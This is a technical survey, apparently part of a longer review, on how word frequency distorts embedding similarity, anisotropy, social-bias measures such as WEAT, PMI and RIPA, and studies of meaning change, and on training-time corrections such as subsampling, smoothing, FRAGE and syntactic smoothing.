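They interpret the distance as random movement around a settled position. But a rare token still moving away from its starting point would also be far from its average, and the measure can't distinguish the two cases.

Their wider theory is that this concentration makes training reinforce a few directions, which produces anisotropy. To test it, they found the directions in which ten models' internal vectors varied most early in training, and compared how strong the training updates were along these directions and along others. Early in training, the updates were often more than ten times as strong along the main directions, and the difference usually shrank later. Part of this difference is inevitable, because the update to a layer is a sum of terms, each proportional to one of the layer's input vectors, and is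 therefore larger in directions where the inputs vary more. In a second test, removing the main directions usually made the updates more isotropic than removing the same number of other directions. Neither test varied token frequency.

In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) measured how crowded the token tables of six recent models are:

| Model | Average cosine between tokens | Length of the average vector |
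|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

By average cosine, GPT-OSS is nearly isotropic, and only SmolLM2, the smallest model, is clearly anisotropic. Shravan calls GPT-OSS by far the most anisotropic because its average vector is so long, but that length depends on the scale of the embedding table. Making every vector 100 times longer would make the average 100 times longer too, without changing any angles.

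A low average doesn't rule out frequency distortion, because it gives every token equal weight and the many rare tokens could hide a cluster of common ones. Shravan didn't test for frequency, but did look up nearest neighbours after subtracting the average vector. The closest tokens to "run" were mostly the same word with a capital letter or a space in front, and "running" and "runner" were not among the top five. These variants probably differ a lot in frequency, so frequency doesn't seem to determine which tokens are closest.

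### Retrieval embeddings

Many search systems now use transformers to turn questions and passages into vectors, then return the passages whose vectors best match the question's. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) links the choice between cosine and rank-based scores to how anisotropic such a model is. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated Zhou and colleagues' test on these vectors, varying frequency while holding human judgements constant.

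The closest evidence is about rare names. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that retrieval models can struggle with questions about less common people, places and things, and that adding outside knowledge about them can help. A model that saw a name only a few times may have learned little about it, so these failures don't show that frequency distorts cosine similarity.

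## How does word frequency mislead measurements of social bias?

To measure a stereotype in text, researchers usually subtract one cosine similarity from another. Errors caused by word frequency cancel only if they are the same size in both similarities. This is likely only when the words for the two social groups are about equally common, and often they aren't.

### The two usual scores

The simple bias score compares a word x with two lists of words. For gender, A might be a list of female words and B a list of male words:

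bias(x) = average of cos(x, a) over A − average of cos(x, b) over B

If "nurse" had an average cosine of 0.35 with the female words and 0.25 with the male words, its score would be 0.10. A positive score means the word leans female, and a negative one means it leans male.

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares two lists of target words, X and Y. In one standard version, X contains European-American first names, Y contains African-American first names, A contains pleasant words and B contains unpleasant ones. The test computes the simple score s for every name, then an effect size:

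d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the names

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. To compute a p-value, the test divides the names into two lists in every other possible way and counts how often the gap is larger than it is for the original lists.

Researchers treat these scores as evidence about the people who wrote the text. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues reported in 2018 that the gender scores of professions in historical text tracked the share of women employed in them. *Gender Gaps Correlate with Gender Bias in Social Media Word Embeddings* compares scores from tweets in 143 countries with gaps in education, politics, economics and health. Ono and colleagues list other studies that apply these tests to clinical notes, court proceedings and travel writing.

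### Frequent words look male

In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2022) computed the simple score for whole vocabularies, using eight female words such as "she", "hers" and "daughter" and eight male words such as "he", "his" and "son". In a widely used set of GloVe vectors, roughly the 3,000 most common words leaned male on average, and the rarer words leaned female. In word2vec vectors trained on Google News, the 100 most common words leaned strongly male, and the less common ones leaned slightly female. Vectors they trained on Wikipedia showed broadly the same patterns.

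Common words might score as male-biased because they really appear in more male contexts. To test this, researchers shuffled the Wikipedia text five times, retrained the vectors after each shuffle and averaged the scores. Shuffling removes any real association between words and gender. The measured male bias still grew with word frequency in both skip-gram and GloVe, and it was large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences. Rare words scored as female-biased in GloVe and slightly male-biased in skip-gram.

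The team thinks the scores pick up the difference in frequency between the male and female words, such as the more than threefold gap between "he" and "she" in Wikipedia. They regard that gap as a bias in its own right, but anyone can measure it by counting words, and a score for stereotyped contexts shouldn't depend on it.

The least common word on the lists may matter more than "he" and "she". "Hers" occurs 5,706 times and "his" 9.6 million times, but the average gives every word on a list the same weight. In the simplified model of shuffled text described earlier, where each vector is a shared vector plus noise that shrinks with frequency, the two lists give a score of about −0.003 for a word that occurs 100 times and about −0.010 for one that occurs a million times. This effect has the same direction as the skip-gram result, and nearly all of it comes from "hers". The calculation depends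 on the simplified model, but it suggests checking the rarest word on each list before running a test.

### Making "he" rare

The score can indicate bias in shuffled text, where none exists, and a second experiment shows how much frequency can change it in ordinary text. In the study that produced the similarity heatmaps, Valentini and colleagues used only "she" and "he" as the two lists. They deleted random sentences containing "he" until the word occurred a million times, then 100,000, then 10,000, and trained new vectors on each version of the text. "She" fell only from about 3.5 million occurrences to 3.3 million. The remaining sentences with "he" were a random sample of the originals, so the mix of contexts stayed the same. The researchers then scored 4,384 words that people had rated for how masculine or feminine they seem.

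Each training method reacted differently:

- In skip-gram, only very frequent words shifted, and they leaned more female as "he" became rarer.
- In FastText, words at all frequencies shifted the same way, and once "he" was rare enough every frequency group leaned female on average.
- In GloVe, common words moved toward whichever of "he" and "she" was more common, and rare words moved toward the less common one.

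The GloVe shifts were large enough to reverse how some words ranked by gender. When "he" was rare, "war", "battle", "new" and "art" all looked more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could look more male than "wrestler". Words that are gendered by definition, such as "daughter" and "grandpa", shifted in the same way as stereotyped words such as "beauty" and "battle".

When the team deleted or duplicated sentences, scores for ethnicity ("african" versus "european") and affluence ("rich" versus "poor") behaved much like the gender scores. The differences between methods were also mostly stable. When the team made "she" rare instead of "he", GloVe and skip-gram showed the same patterns as before, but FastText didn't, and the team had no explanation.

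The most extreme version of the corpus has over 300 uses of "she" for each "he", whereas ordinary Wikipedia has about three of "he" for each "she". The reversals therefore show what can happen when the groups' words differ greatly in frequency, and the error in an ordinary comparison of "he" and "she" is probably smaller. Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing word lists with similar average frequencies, though this is hard to do for every word on a long list.

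### A flaw in WEAT's arithmetic

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue mathematically that WEAT also requires its attribute words, such as "male" and "female", to be equally common. Suppose a neutral word has the same dot product with both. Cosine similarity divides each dot product by the length of the attribute word's vector. If the vector for "male" is 10% longer because the word is more common, a neutral word with a cosine similarity of 0.30 to "female" has a similarity of only 0.27 to "male", so it appears to lean female.

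This argument assumes that vector length rises with frequency and that skip-gram's context vectors are scaled copies of its word vectors. Mimno and Thompson found that the second assumption roughly held in GloVe, but in skip-gram the context vectors pointed almost opposite to the word vectors. The argument also predicts the wrong direction for skip-gram's common words, which leaned toward the more frequent male words. Vector length may add to the error, but it can't be the main cause of that pattern.

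Their second objection concerns very short lists. With one target word on each side, WEAT's effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the difference in cosines, because the standard deviation is exactly half that difference. With "masculine" and "feminine" as the attributes, "door" was more male than "curtain", but with "man" and "woman" it was more female. WEAT gave both results a p-value of 0, but two words can be split into two lists in only two ways, so the p-value can only be 0 or 0.5. The standard tests have between 6 and 32 words in each target list, so their results are harder to manipulate, though the choice of attribute words still matters.

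### Counting instead of comparing vectors

Valentini and colleagues compared the simple score with one that needs no vectors. It is the difference between a word's PMI with the female list and its PMI with the male list:

PMI(x, A) − PMI(x, B) = log [ P(x, A) / (P(x) P(A)) ] − log [ P(x, B) / (P(x) P(B)) ] = log [ P(x | A) / P(x | B) ]

P(x | A) is the probability of finding x near a word from A. The frequency of x, P(x), appears in both PMI terms and cancels. *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2021) shows with calculus that the gap between two PMI values has a derivative of zero with respect to P(x). The frequencies of the two lists don't affect the score either, because each probability is conditional on its own list. A score of log 2, or 0.69, means that x is twice as likely to appear near a female word as near a male one.

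On the ordinary Wikipedia text, no frequency group leaned strongly either way by this score. On the shuffled text, the average score was about the same at every frequency. Both versions leaned slightly male throughout, and the paper doesn't explain why.

The PMI score is noisy for rare words because they have few co-occurrences, and it needs a small smoothing constant to handle words that never appear near one of the lists. However, the uncertainty is easy to calculate. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021) shows that an odds ratio approximates the score, which gives a confidence interval for each word. Suppose the female and male lists each have a million neighbours in total. A common word that appears 400 times near the female list and 200 times near the male list scores 0.69, with a 95% interval from about 0.52 to 0.86. A rare word that appears 4 times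 and 2 times gets the same score, but its interval runs from −1.0 to 2.4, so it could lean female or male.

The score also measures only first-order association, so it misses links that come from words sharing similar contexts, such as the one between "nurse" and "female". It can't recognise synonyms either, so researchers may need longer word lists to capture the same idea. Still, *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* reports that the score gives results comparable to those of GloVe and skip-gram on two gender tests, one about occupations and one about names.

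Ethayarajh and colleagues propose a measure that keeps the vectors but drops the division by length. Their relational inner product association (RIPA) is the dot product of a word's vector w with a direction b of length 1. For a single pair of words, x and y,

RIPA(w) = w · b, where b = (x − y) / ‖x − y‖

With several pairs, b is the main direction that their differences share. If skip-gram fitted its targets perfectly, and the context vectors really were scaled copies of the word vectors, RIPA for one pair would equal

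C × log [ p(w | x) / p(w | y) ]

where C depends on x and y but not on w. This is the PMI-based score multiplied by a constant, so the two measures would rank all words in the same order. Ethayarajh and colleagues used this formula for the comparison of corpus and vectors described earlier. The table gives the average strength of gender association in each, ignoring direction.

| Words | Expected from the corpus | Found in the vectors |
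|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition, such as "queen" (164) | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| Gender-stereotyped, such as "nurse" (68) | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| Neutral, chosen at random (200) | 0.125 | 0.119 |

"Nurse" went from 0.190 on the female side to 1.047, while "doctor" went from 0.135 to 0.059. The "expected" column depends on two constants that Ethayarajh and colleagues estimated, but a wrong estimate would change all three rows by about the same proportion, so it can't explain why only two of them grew. The neutral words all occurred at least 10,000 times, so the experiment doesn't show whether training makes rare words look gendered. RIPA also has no significance test, because the reliability of an association depends on co-occurrence counts that the vectors don't contain. Valentini and colleagues left RIPA out of their shuffling experiment, so the evidence that it resists frequency distortion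 is mostly theoretical.

### Black names on Twitter

Differences in name frequency produced a convincing but false result in a study of American cities. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 metropolitan areas. Many areas had too little text to train good vectors, so the researchers first trained a CBOW model on a sample from all the areas, then continued training a separate copy for each area on 500,000 of its tweets. They used WEAT to measure how much more closely each copy associated white names than Black names with pleasant words. They repeated the process five times and averaged the scores.

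The table shows how strongly the WEAT scores were associated with five measures related to racial prejudice. Without controls, a value of 1 would be a perfect correlation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. The standard controls include poverty, education, population density and region.

| Measure | No controls | Standard controls | Controlling for frequency of Black names | Controlling for share of Black residents |
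|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23* | 0.22* | 0.06 | 0.12* |
| Explicit bias | 0.23* | 0.14* | 0.10 | 0.16* |
| Residential segregation | −0.19* | −0.12* | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23* | −0.18* | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19* | −0.10* | −0.05 | −0.09 |

Implicit bias is measured with a test of how quickly people pair white and Black faces with pleasant and unpleasant words. The standard controls barely weakened its link with WEAT, but controlling for how often Black names appeared among all the names on the test's lists reduced the link to 0.06.

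The proposed mechanism is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency together, so rare names end up nearer to unpleasant words. Black names are rarer in places where few Black Americans live, so WEAT scores indicate more prejudice there regardless of what residents write. This may also explain why three of the measures are related to WEAT scores in the wrong direction. For example, areas with more racial resentment had lower WEAT scores.

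Van Loon and colleagues conclude that name frequency explains all the correlations. This is well supported for implicit bias but less so for segregation, where the coefficient is −0.12 under all three sets of controls and only its significance changes. A nonsignificant result also means only that the WEAT scores added nothing detectable to a simple count of names in this dataset, so the scores may still contain information about prejudice.

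### Rare names in language models

The evidence is less consistent for contextual models. *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2021) studied 3,757 American first names in BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet, labelling each name with the gender and racial group of most people who have it. The median white male name appeared 28,455 times in Wikipedia, compared with 1,566 times for the median Black female name. BERT represented 62% of white male names with a single token, but only 8% of Black female names, and split the rest into several tokens.

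One study placed each name in the sentence "This person's name is …" and measured its association with pleasant and unpleasant words. Among minority names in BERT, rarer names tended to have less pleasant associations, with a rank correlation of 0.492 between frequency and pleasantness when the study used lists of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. With lists of eight words each, the correlation was −0.021. GPT-2 showed almost no correlation with either list, XLNet had −0.139 and 0.020, and T5 had 0.020 and 0.229. Whether rarer names have less pleasant associations therefore depends heavily on the model and the word list.

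For gender, however, the more common a female name was, the more closely BERT associated it with family rather than career (a correlation of −0.553 between frequency and career association). Simply adding text that mentions women could therefore make this bias score worse.

A more consistent finding is that rare names' vectors vary less from sentence to sentence. Wolfe and Caliskan took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "Taylor", replaced it with each of the other names in turn, and compared each name's 1,000 vectors with one another. In all four models, the correlation between a name's frequency and the similarity of its vectors was between −0.52 and −0.76. This agrees with the earlier finding that BERT's vectors for common words spread more widely. Wolfe and Caliskan took this as a sign that the models had overfitted to the few contexts in which rare names appeared in the training data.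 Part of their evidence was a comparison between layers, but Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported a bug in that comparison. After the correction, there was no demonstrable link between name frequency and similarity across layers, so it is still unclear why rare names' vectors vary less.

### Rich and poor countries

Country names show a similar effect, and richer countries tend to be named more often. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, found a correlation of 0.82 between how often a country's name appears in BERT's training text and the country's gross domestic product. They compared the vectors of the 134 countries whose names are single tokens in BERT. France had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with 21 other countries, and Haiti with 59. A search system that treated 0.7 as a match would confuse Haiti with other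 countries far more often than it would France.

The average effect is much smaller than this example suggests. The rarest tenth of country names had an average cosine similarity of 0.610 with each other, compared with 0.582 for the most common tenth. Frequency explained 8% of the variation in how similar a country was to the others. It explained 9% when every name appeared in identical sentences, which rules out differences in what the test sentences said about each country as the cause.

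Frequency made more difference when BERT had to fill in a missing country name. Zhou and colleagues hid the name in 100 Wikipedia sentences per country. BERT predicted it correctly 42% of the time for high-frequency countries and 26% for low-frequency ones. The ten countries it predicted most often made up a quarter of its predictions, and the ten it predicted least often made up 2%. It completed "The poorest country in the world is …" with China, India and Brazil.

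Training on more text didn't solve the problem. A BERT model trained on Wikipedia in 104 additional languages was right 29% of the time for rich countries and 15% for poor ones, probably because other large Wikipedias, such as German and French, have the same imbalance. Further training on 1,000 sentences for each of 20 chosen countries raised accuracy on those countries by 13% but lowered it by 3% on the others. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation* (2024) also attributes models' difficulty in telling under-represented places apart to uneven frequencies in training data.

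### Words that seem to change their meaning

Frequency effects can also look like historical changes in meaning. To study how meanings shift, researchers train vectors on text from each decade and measure the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between a word's vectors in successive decades. In 2016 Hamilton and colleagues used this method to propose a "law of conformity", that frequent words change meaning more slowly, and a "law of innovation", that words with many senses change faster.

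A rare word would seem to change more than a common one even if its meaning stayed the same, because each decade's vector comes from a small, noisy sample. In the simplified noise model, the vectors from two decades have an average cosine of only 0.50 for a word that occurs 1,000 times per decade.

Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, tested the link between word frequency and apparent change in meaning, using five-word snippets of English fiction from 1900 to 1999. They shuffled the snippets randomly across decades, keeping each snippet intact. Every "decade" then had the same mix of old and new writing, so no word's meaning could change from one to the next. The correlation between frequency and apparent change was −0.748 in the real decades and −0.747 in the shuffled ones.

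A regression that also allowed for differences between individual words separated the real decades from the mixed ones a little better. Frequency explained 67% of the variation in apparent change in the real decades and 56% in the mixed ones. Adding the number of senses raised these figures to 68% and 60%, so the two proposed laws together explained about 8 percentage points beyond the artefact. Dubossarsky and colleagues conclude that the effects may be real but much smaller than earlier work claimed.

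To find where the artefact enters, they also drew 30 random samples from fiction published in 1999 and compared each word's vectors across the samples. The correlation between a word's frequency and its apparent change was −0.915 for raw counts, −0.295 for PMI scores with negative values set to zero, and −0.793 after singular value decomposition compressed those PMI scores to 300 dimensions. The compression altered rare words' vectors more than common words', which restored most of the dependence on frequency that PMI had removed. With the uncompressed PMI scores, frequency explained 8% of the variation in apparent change in the real decades and none in the mixed ones.

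## What can be corrected before and during training?

In the study of meaning change, PMI scores with negative values set to zero removed most of the false link with word frequency. Some frequency distortion therefore depends on choices researchers make before comparing vectors. Word2vec and GloVe have several such settings built in, which their designers chose mainly for speed and better results on language tests. Later methods change the training objective specifically to weaken the effect of frequency. Because frequency is related to grammar and how general a word is, any of these methods may also remove useful information.

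### Skipping common words

Seeing "France" near "Paris" tells a skip-gram model something about France, but seeing it near "the" tells it very little. Word2vec therefore has an option, called subsampling, that randomly discards some occurrences of common words before training. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, the probability of discarding an occurrence of word w is

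1 − √(t / f(w))

where f(w) is the word's share of the corpus and t is a threshold, typically 0.00001. A word that makes up 5.89% of the text, as "the" does, keeps only 1.3% of its occurrences. A word that makes up one in every 10,000 keeps 32%, and "isotropy", which is below the threshold, keeps them all. "The" goes from being 1.7 million times as common as "isotropy" to about 22,000 times. The gap between "he" and "she" in Wikipedia shrinks from a factor of 3.3 to 1.8. (The released code uses a slightly different formula, as Levy and colleagues point out, under which words up to about 2.6 times the threshold keep every occurrence.)

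A pair remains only if both of its words remain. The table shows the effect on the "doctor" example in a corpus 1,000 times larger with the same proportions. It assumes that a word's share of the pairs equals its share of the text, so 10% of the occurrences of "doctor" remain.

| Neighbour | Occurrences kept | Pairs with "doctor" before | Pairs with "doctor" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1.3% | 60,000 | 77 |
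| hospital | 14% | 20,000 | 283 |
| stethoscopic | 100% | 1,000 | 100 |

"Hospital" becomes the most common of the three neighbours. However, the number of pairs expected by chance shrinks in almost the same proportion as the observed number, so the PMI scores that skip-gram is trained to approximate hardly change. Subsampling mostly changes how much weight training gives to each pair, so it is unlikely to remove frequency distortion by itself. Quigley subsampled at the usual threshold, and the skip-gram vectors from shuffled text still had hubs.

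Mikolov and colleagues tested subsampling of frequent words on a billion words of news. With five negative samples, it cut training time from 38 minutes to 14. Accuracy rose from 54% to 58% on analogies about meaning but fell from 63% to 61% on analogies about grammar. The loss on grammar makes sense, because a nearby "the" is weak evidence of what a word means but good evidence that it is a noun.

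### Dropping negative scores

Two words that never meet have a PMI of minus infinity. Replacing only these values with zero creates an odd ranking, since a pair that meets less often than chance predicts then scores lower than a pair that never meets. Positive PMI avoids this by replacing every negative score with zero:

PPMI(w, c) = max(PMI(w, c), 0)

The survey *Distributional Measures of Semantic Distance* (2012) explains that Church and Hanks showed negative scores are also hard to estimate with confidence. In the original "doctor" corpus, "doctor" and a word as common as "hospital" would be expected to co-occur 0.5 times by chance, so finding no pairs doesn't show that they co-occur less often than chance.

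Salle and Villavicencio (2019) found in *Why So Down?* that positive scores provided most of the information about both meaning and grammar, while negative scores added almost nothing except grammar. This may help explain why PPMI vectors did worse than skip-gram on analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest" in tests by Levy and colleagues. With a window of two words, PPMI vectors got at most 53.5% right, compared with 64.4% for skip-gram, which, unlike PPMI, uses negative associations.

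PPMI doesn't fix PMI's main fault, because "stethoscopic" still scores 9.97 bits. Shifted PPMI copies skip-gram by subtracting log k from PMI before setting negative scores to zero. With k = 5, it lowers "stethoscopic" to 7.64 bits and "hospital" to 3.00, so the gap between them stays the same.

### Smoothing the neighbour counts

Word2vec draws negative samples in proportion to word frequency raised to the power 0.75, so it samples rare words more often than it would using plain frequency. Mikolov and colleagues chose this power because it worked better than both plain frequency and equal probabilities on every task they tried.

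Levy and colleagues applied the same idea to PMI and called it context distribution smoothing. The formula becomes

PMI₀.₇₅(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P₀.₇₅(c)) ]

where P₀.₇₅(c) is the neighbour's count raised to the power 0.75, divided by the sum of all such values. The sum is the same for every neighbour, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. The table gives each neighbour's score with "doctor", in bits above the score for "the".

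| Neighbour | Ordinary PMI | Smoothed PMI |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 |
| hospital | 5.32 | 3.60 |
| stethoscopic | 9.97 | 6.00 |

Smoothing cuts the lead of "stethoscopic" over "hospital" from 4.64 bits to 2.40. A word that appears beside "doctor" once then outranks "hospital" only if it has nine or fewer pairs in total, whereas without smoothing it could have up to 24. But smoothing also cuts the lead of "hospital" over "the" from 5.32 bits to 3.60, so a real associate stands out less from a word that appears with almost everything.

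Smoothing in effect adds a quarter of the logarithm of the neighbour's count to each score. This counters PMI's bias toward rare neighbours by deliberately favouring common ones, which is also a frequency distortion. In skip-gram the added amount depends only on the neighbour, so it is the same for "doctor" as for "anchor" and can't help distinguish them.

### What the settings contribute

To measure how much such settings matter, Levy and colleagues built 672 sets of vectors from 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They used PPMI, PPMI compressed by singular value decomposition, skip-gram and GloVe, and tested the vectors on six sets of similarity ratings and two sets of analogies. For each setting, the table gives the difference in percentage points between the best score with it on and the best score with it off. For PPMI, "several negative samples" means shifted PPMI.

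| Setting | Method | Related words | Rare words | Grammar analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling | PPMI | +1.9 | −3.8 | −12.2 |
| Subsampling | Skip-gram | +2.2 | −0.4 | −5.4 |
| Several negative samples | PPMI | +4.9 | +2.2 | −9.2 |
| Several negative samples | Skip-gram | +2.9 | +1.5 | +2.1 |
| Smoothing at 0.75 | PPMI | +2.8 | +3.5 | +9.2 |
| Smoothing at 0.75 | Skip-gram | +1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

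Smoothing is the only setting that Levy and colleagues recommend always using. It raised PPMI's scores by about three points on average and almost never hurt, but it raised skip-gram's by only about 0.3 points, probably because skip-gram already gives little weight to pairs with rare words. Subsampling was a poor choice for grammar tasks. It also slightly lowered skip-gram's score on rare words, contrary to the original claim that it helps with them.

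GloVe's bias terms can replace both the shift and the smoothing and are more flexible, but skip-gram still outperformed GloVe on every task when both had well-chosen settings. Across the study, choosing good settings often improved results more than changing methods did.

These tests measured agreement with human answers, so a setting could raise the scores without removing the frequency distortion. That seems to happen, since Valentini and colleagues varied the smoothing and the number of negative samples on shuffled text and found that frequency affected similarity in every setting. They didn't vary subsampling.

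### Training vectors to hide their frequency

A more direct approach is to penalise vectors that reveal how common their words are. Gong and colleagues do this with FRAGE (frequency-agnostic word embedding), which trains a small classifier to tell popular words from rare ones by their vectors, while training the vectors to make the classifier fail. "Popular" again means the most frequent 20% of the vocabulary.

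Let f(w) be the classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely it is that word w is rare. Its loss is

L_D = average of log f(w) over popular words + average of log(1 − f(w)) over rare words

Taking the two averages separately stops the rare words, which are 80% of the vocabulary, from dominating. A classifier that gives every popular word 0.1 and every rare word 0.9 has an L_D of −4.61. One that can't tell them apart and always answers 0.5 has an L_D of −1.39. If L_T is the loss on the main task, such as skip-gram's, the vectors and the rest of the model try to minimise

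L_T − λ L_D

with λ set to 0.1. The penalty is therefore 0.46 when the classifier does well and 0.14 when it is guessing. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a batch of text and a batch of popular and rare words from the vocabulary.
2. Adjust the vectors and the main model to lower L_T − λ L_D, with the classifier fixed.
3. Adjust the classifier to lower L_D, with the vectors fixed.

Gong and colleagues added this to existing models for several tasks. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about each next word, so a lower score is better. BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with human translations.

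| Task | Measure | Without FRAGE | With FRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of rare words | Correlation with people × 100 | 52.67 | 58.12 |
| Similarity, WordSim-353 | Correlation with people × 100 | 66.74 | 69.35 |
| Language modelling, Penn Treebank | Perplexity | 57.3 | 56.1 |
| Language modelling, WikiText-2 | Perplexity | 65.8 | 63.4 |
| English to German | BLEU | 27.30 | 28.36 |
| German to English | BLEU | 33.12 | 33.97 |

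The gain in similarity was biggest on rare words, and the gain in language modelling was bigger on WikiText-2 than on Penn Treebank, which has fewer rare words. Gong and colleagues also tried a simpler correction, weighting each word's loss by the inverse of its frequency, but BLEU fell to 26.04 for English to German and 31.04 for German to English.

It is less clear why FRAGE works. A conference reviewer of the paper by Gong and colleagues pointed out that the method mixes rare and popular words together but does not directly move a rare word toward words of similar meaning, so "Peking" could end up among popular words and still be far from "Beijing". Another reviewer noted that the paper had no significance tests, no check that the translations used more rare words, and no comparison with vectors built from spelling fragments, which also help with rare words.

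The two-way split is also crude. "The" and a word just inside the top 20% both count as popular, so the classifier isn't trained to separate them and the vectors aren't trained to remove the difference. Yet in skip-gram vectors trained on shuffled text, similarity varied with frequency among fairly common words too. The classifier can also use anything that correlates with frequency. The rare words were mostly nouns, while the popular group includes nearly all the grammatical words, so training the vectors to fool the classifier may remove some grammatical information. The main task's loss limits this effect, because it penalizes removing information the task needs.

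The language models in these tests were recurrent networks, which transformers have since replaced. *Unsupervised Sentence Representation Learning with Frequency-induced Adversarial Tuning and Incomplete Sentence Filtering* (2023) adapts the idea to pre-trained transformers. A classifier predicts each token's frequency label, and the model learns to make that prediction harder.

### Sharing the signal among similar words

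Language models usually learn from a target that gives the correct token a probability of 1 and all others 0. A rare token is seldom the correct one, so it gets little useful training. In *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing*, Diehl Martinez, Goriely and colleagues (2024) give part of the target probability to tokens whose grammatical role is similar to that of the correct token.

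A tagger labels every word in the training text with one of 12 parts of speech. Each token then gets a list of 12 numbers showing how often it appears as each part of speech, and the cosine between two lists measures how similar the tokens' roles are. During training, the correct token gets 1 − α of the target probability. The other tokens share α in proportion to exp(s/0.025), where s is their similarity to the correct token, so a token with a similarity of 1 gets about 55 times as much as one with 0.9. Rare verbs therefore get some of the training signal whenever the correct token is a verb.

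They measured the effect with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. It can pass just by favoring common words when the grammatical sentence contains the more common word, as in "Grace's piano teachers are known" and "Grace's piano teachers are replied". They ranked the pairs by how much more common the words of the grammatical sentence were, then subtracted a model's accuracy on the bottom third from its accuracy on the top third. Ordinary small transformers had gaps of up to 13.7 points.

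They then trained small RoBERTa models on 10 million tokens, mostly transcribed speech and other text suited to children. The comparison included ordinary label smoothing, which shares α equally among all tokens. "Fading" means α falls steadily to zero during training.

| Training target | α | Accuracy gap | Average cosine between tokens | BLiMP accuracy | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
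| Ordinary | 0 | 9.8 | 0.51 | 71.4% | 69.6% |
| Label smoothing | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.40 | 73.0% | 69.0% |
| Syntactic smoothing | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.40 | 73.2% | 69.7% |
| Syntactic smoothing | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.34 | 72.1% | 67.2% |
| Syntactic smoothing, fading | 0.8 | 5.2 | 0.31 | 72.2% | 67.7% |

Syntactic smoothing with α = 0.5 removed the gap, but ordinary label smoothing removed most of it without using any grammatical information. When Diehl Martinez and colleagues measured the similarity of roles differently, the gap at α = 0.5 was 3.6 points, so the near-perfect result depends partly on the similarity measure. Overall BLiMP accuracy rose by only 0.7 points while the gap shrank by 10, which suggests that losses on other pairs offset most of the gains on pairs with rare correct words.

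The method also blurs differences between words of the same type. The paper's example of a rare word is "obnebulated", meaning covered in mist. Its vector would move toward the average verb, which would help the model use the word in a sentence but not learn its meaning. Accuracy on MNLI, which depends on meaning, fell by 2.4 points at α = 0.5, although Diehl Martinez and colleagues don't consider the loss substantial. All the models were small and trained only on English.

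Building word representations from spelling has a similar limit. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tested small language models on rare words and found that, as words became rarer, those that process text one character at a time lost little accuracy on grammar but much more on meaning. An ending such as "-ed" marks a word as a past-tense verb, but spelling often gives little indication of a word's meaning.

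### Changing how rare tokens learn

If the next word in a song credit is "Bobby", ordinary training lowers a model's score for "Bob", which is useful, but also for "cat", which was already unlikely. *Stop Jostling* (Turumtaev, 2026) excludes from the loss any token whose probability is already far below that of the correct one, so irrelevant contexts no longer move that token's vector.

The test used a tiny model trained on Shakespeare one character at a time. In 2% of the sentences, Turumtaev replaced every character with a separate code to imitate a language with little training text. With the strictest cutoff tested without other changes, accuracy rose from 31.5% to 37.1% on the imitation language and from 51.9% to 53.0% on ordinary text. But perplexity also rose, from 10.65 to 17.30 on the imitation language and from 5.04 to 9.33 on ordinary text, because the model no longer learned to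 give unlikely tokens very low probabilities. Sharpening the model's probabilities after training reversed most of this increase. The imitation language is a recoded copy of English, so the result may not carry over to real languages.

The training algorithm can also disadvantage rare tokens. Most language models are trained with a version of Adam, which scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. A setting called β₂ controls how far back Adam's record of those gradients extends. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) found that, in a small language model, Adam typically gave rare tokens only about 7% of the probability their frequency warranted when β₂ was 0.95, and about 94% when it was 0.999. Raising β₂ brings the predictions closer to the true frequencies, so it doesn't remove frequency information. The experiment didn't examine whether it improves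 the tokens' vectors.

Li, Larson and Leach (2026) revisit loss weighting in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*. They weight each token's loss by the number of times the token occurs in its passage, multiplied by a factor that is larger for tokens found in few passages. In tests on five models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters, the weighting shortened the passages that models memorised word for word by 14% on average, without raising perplexity.

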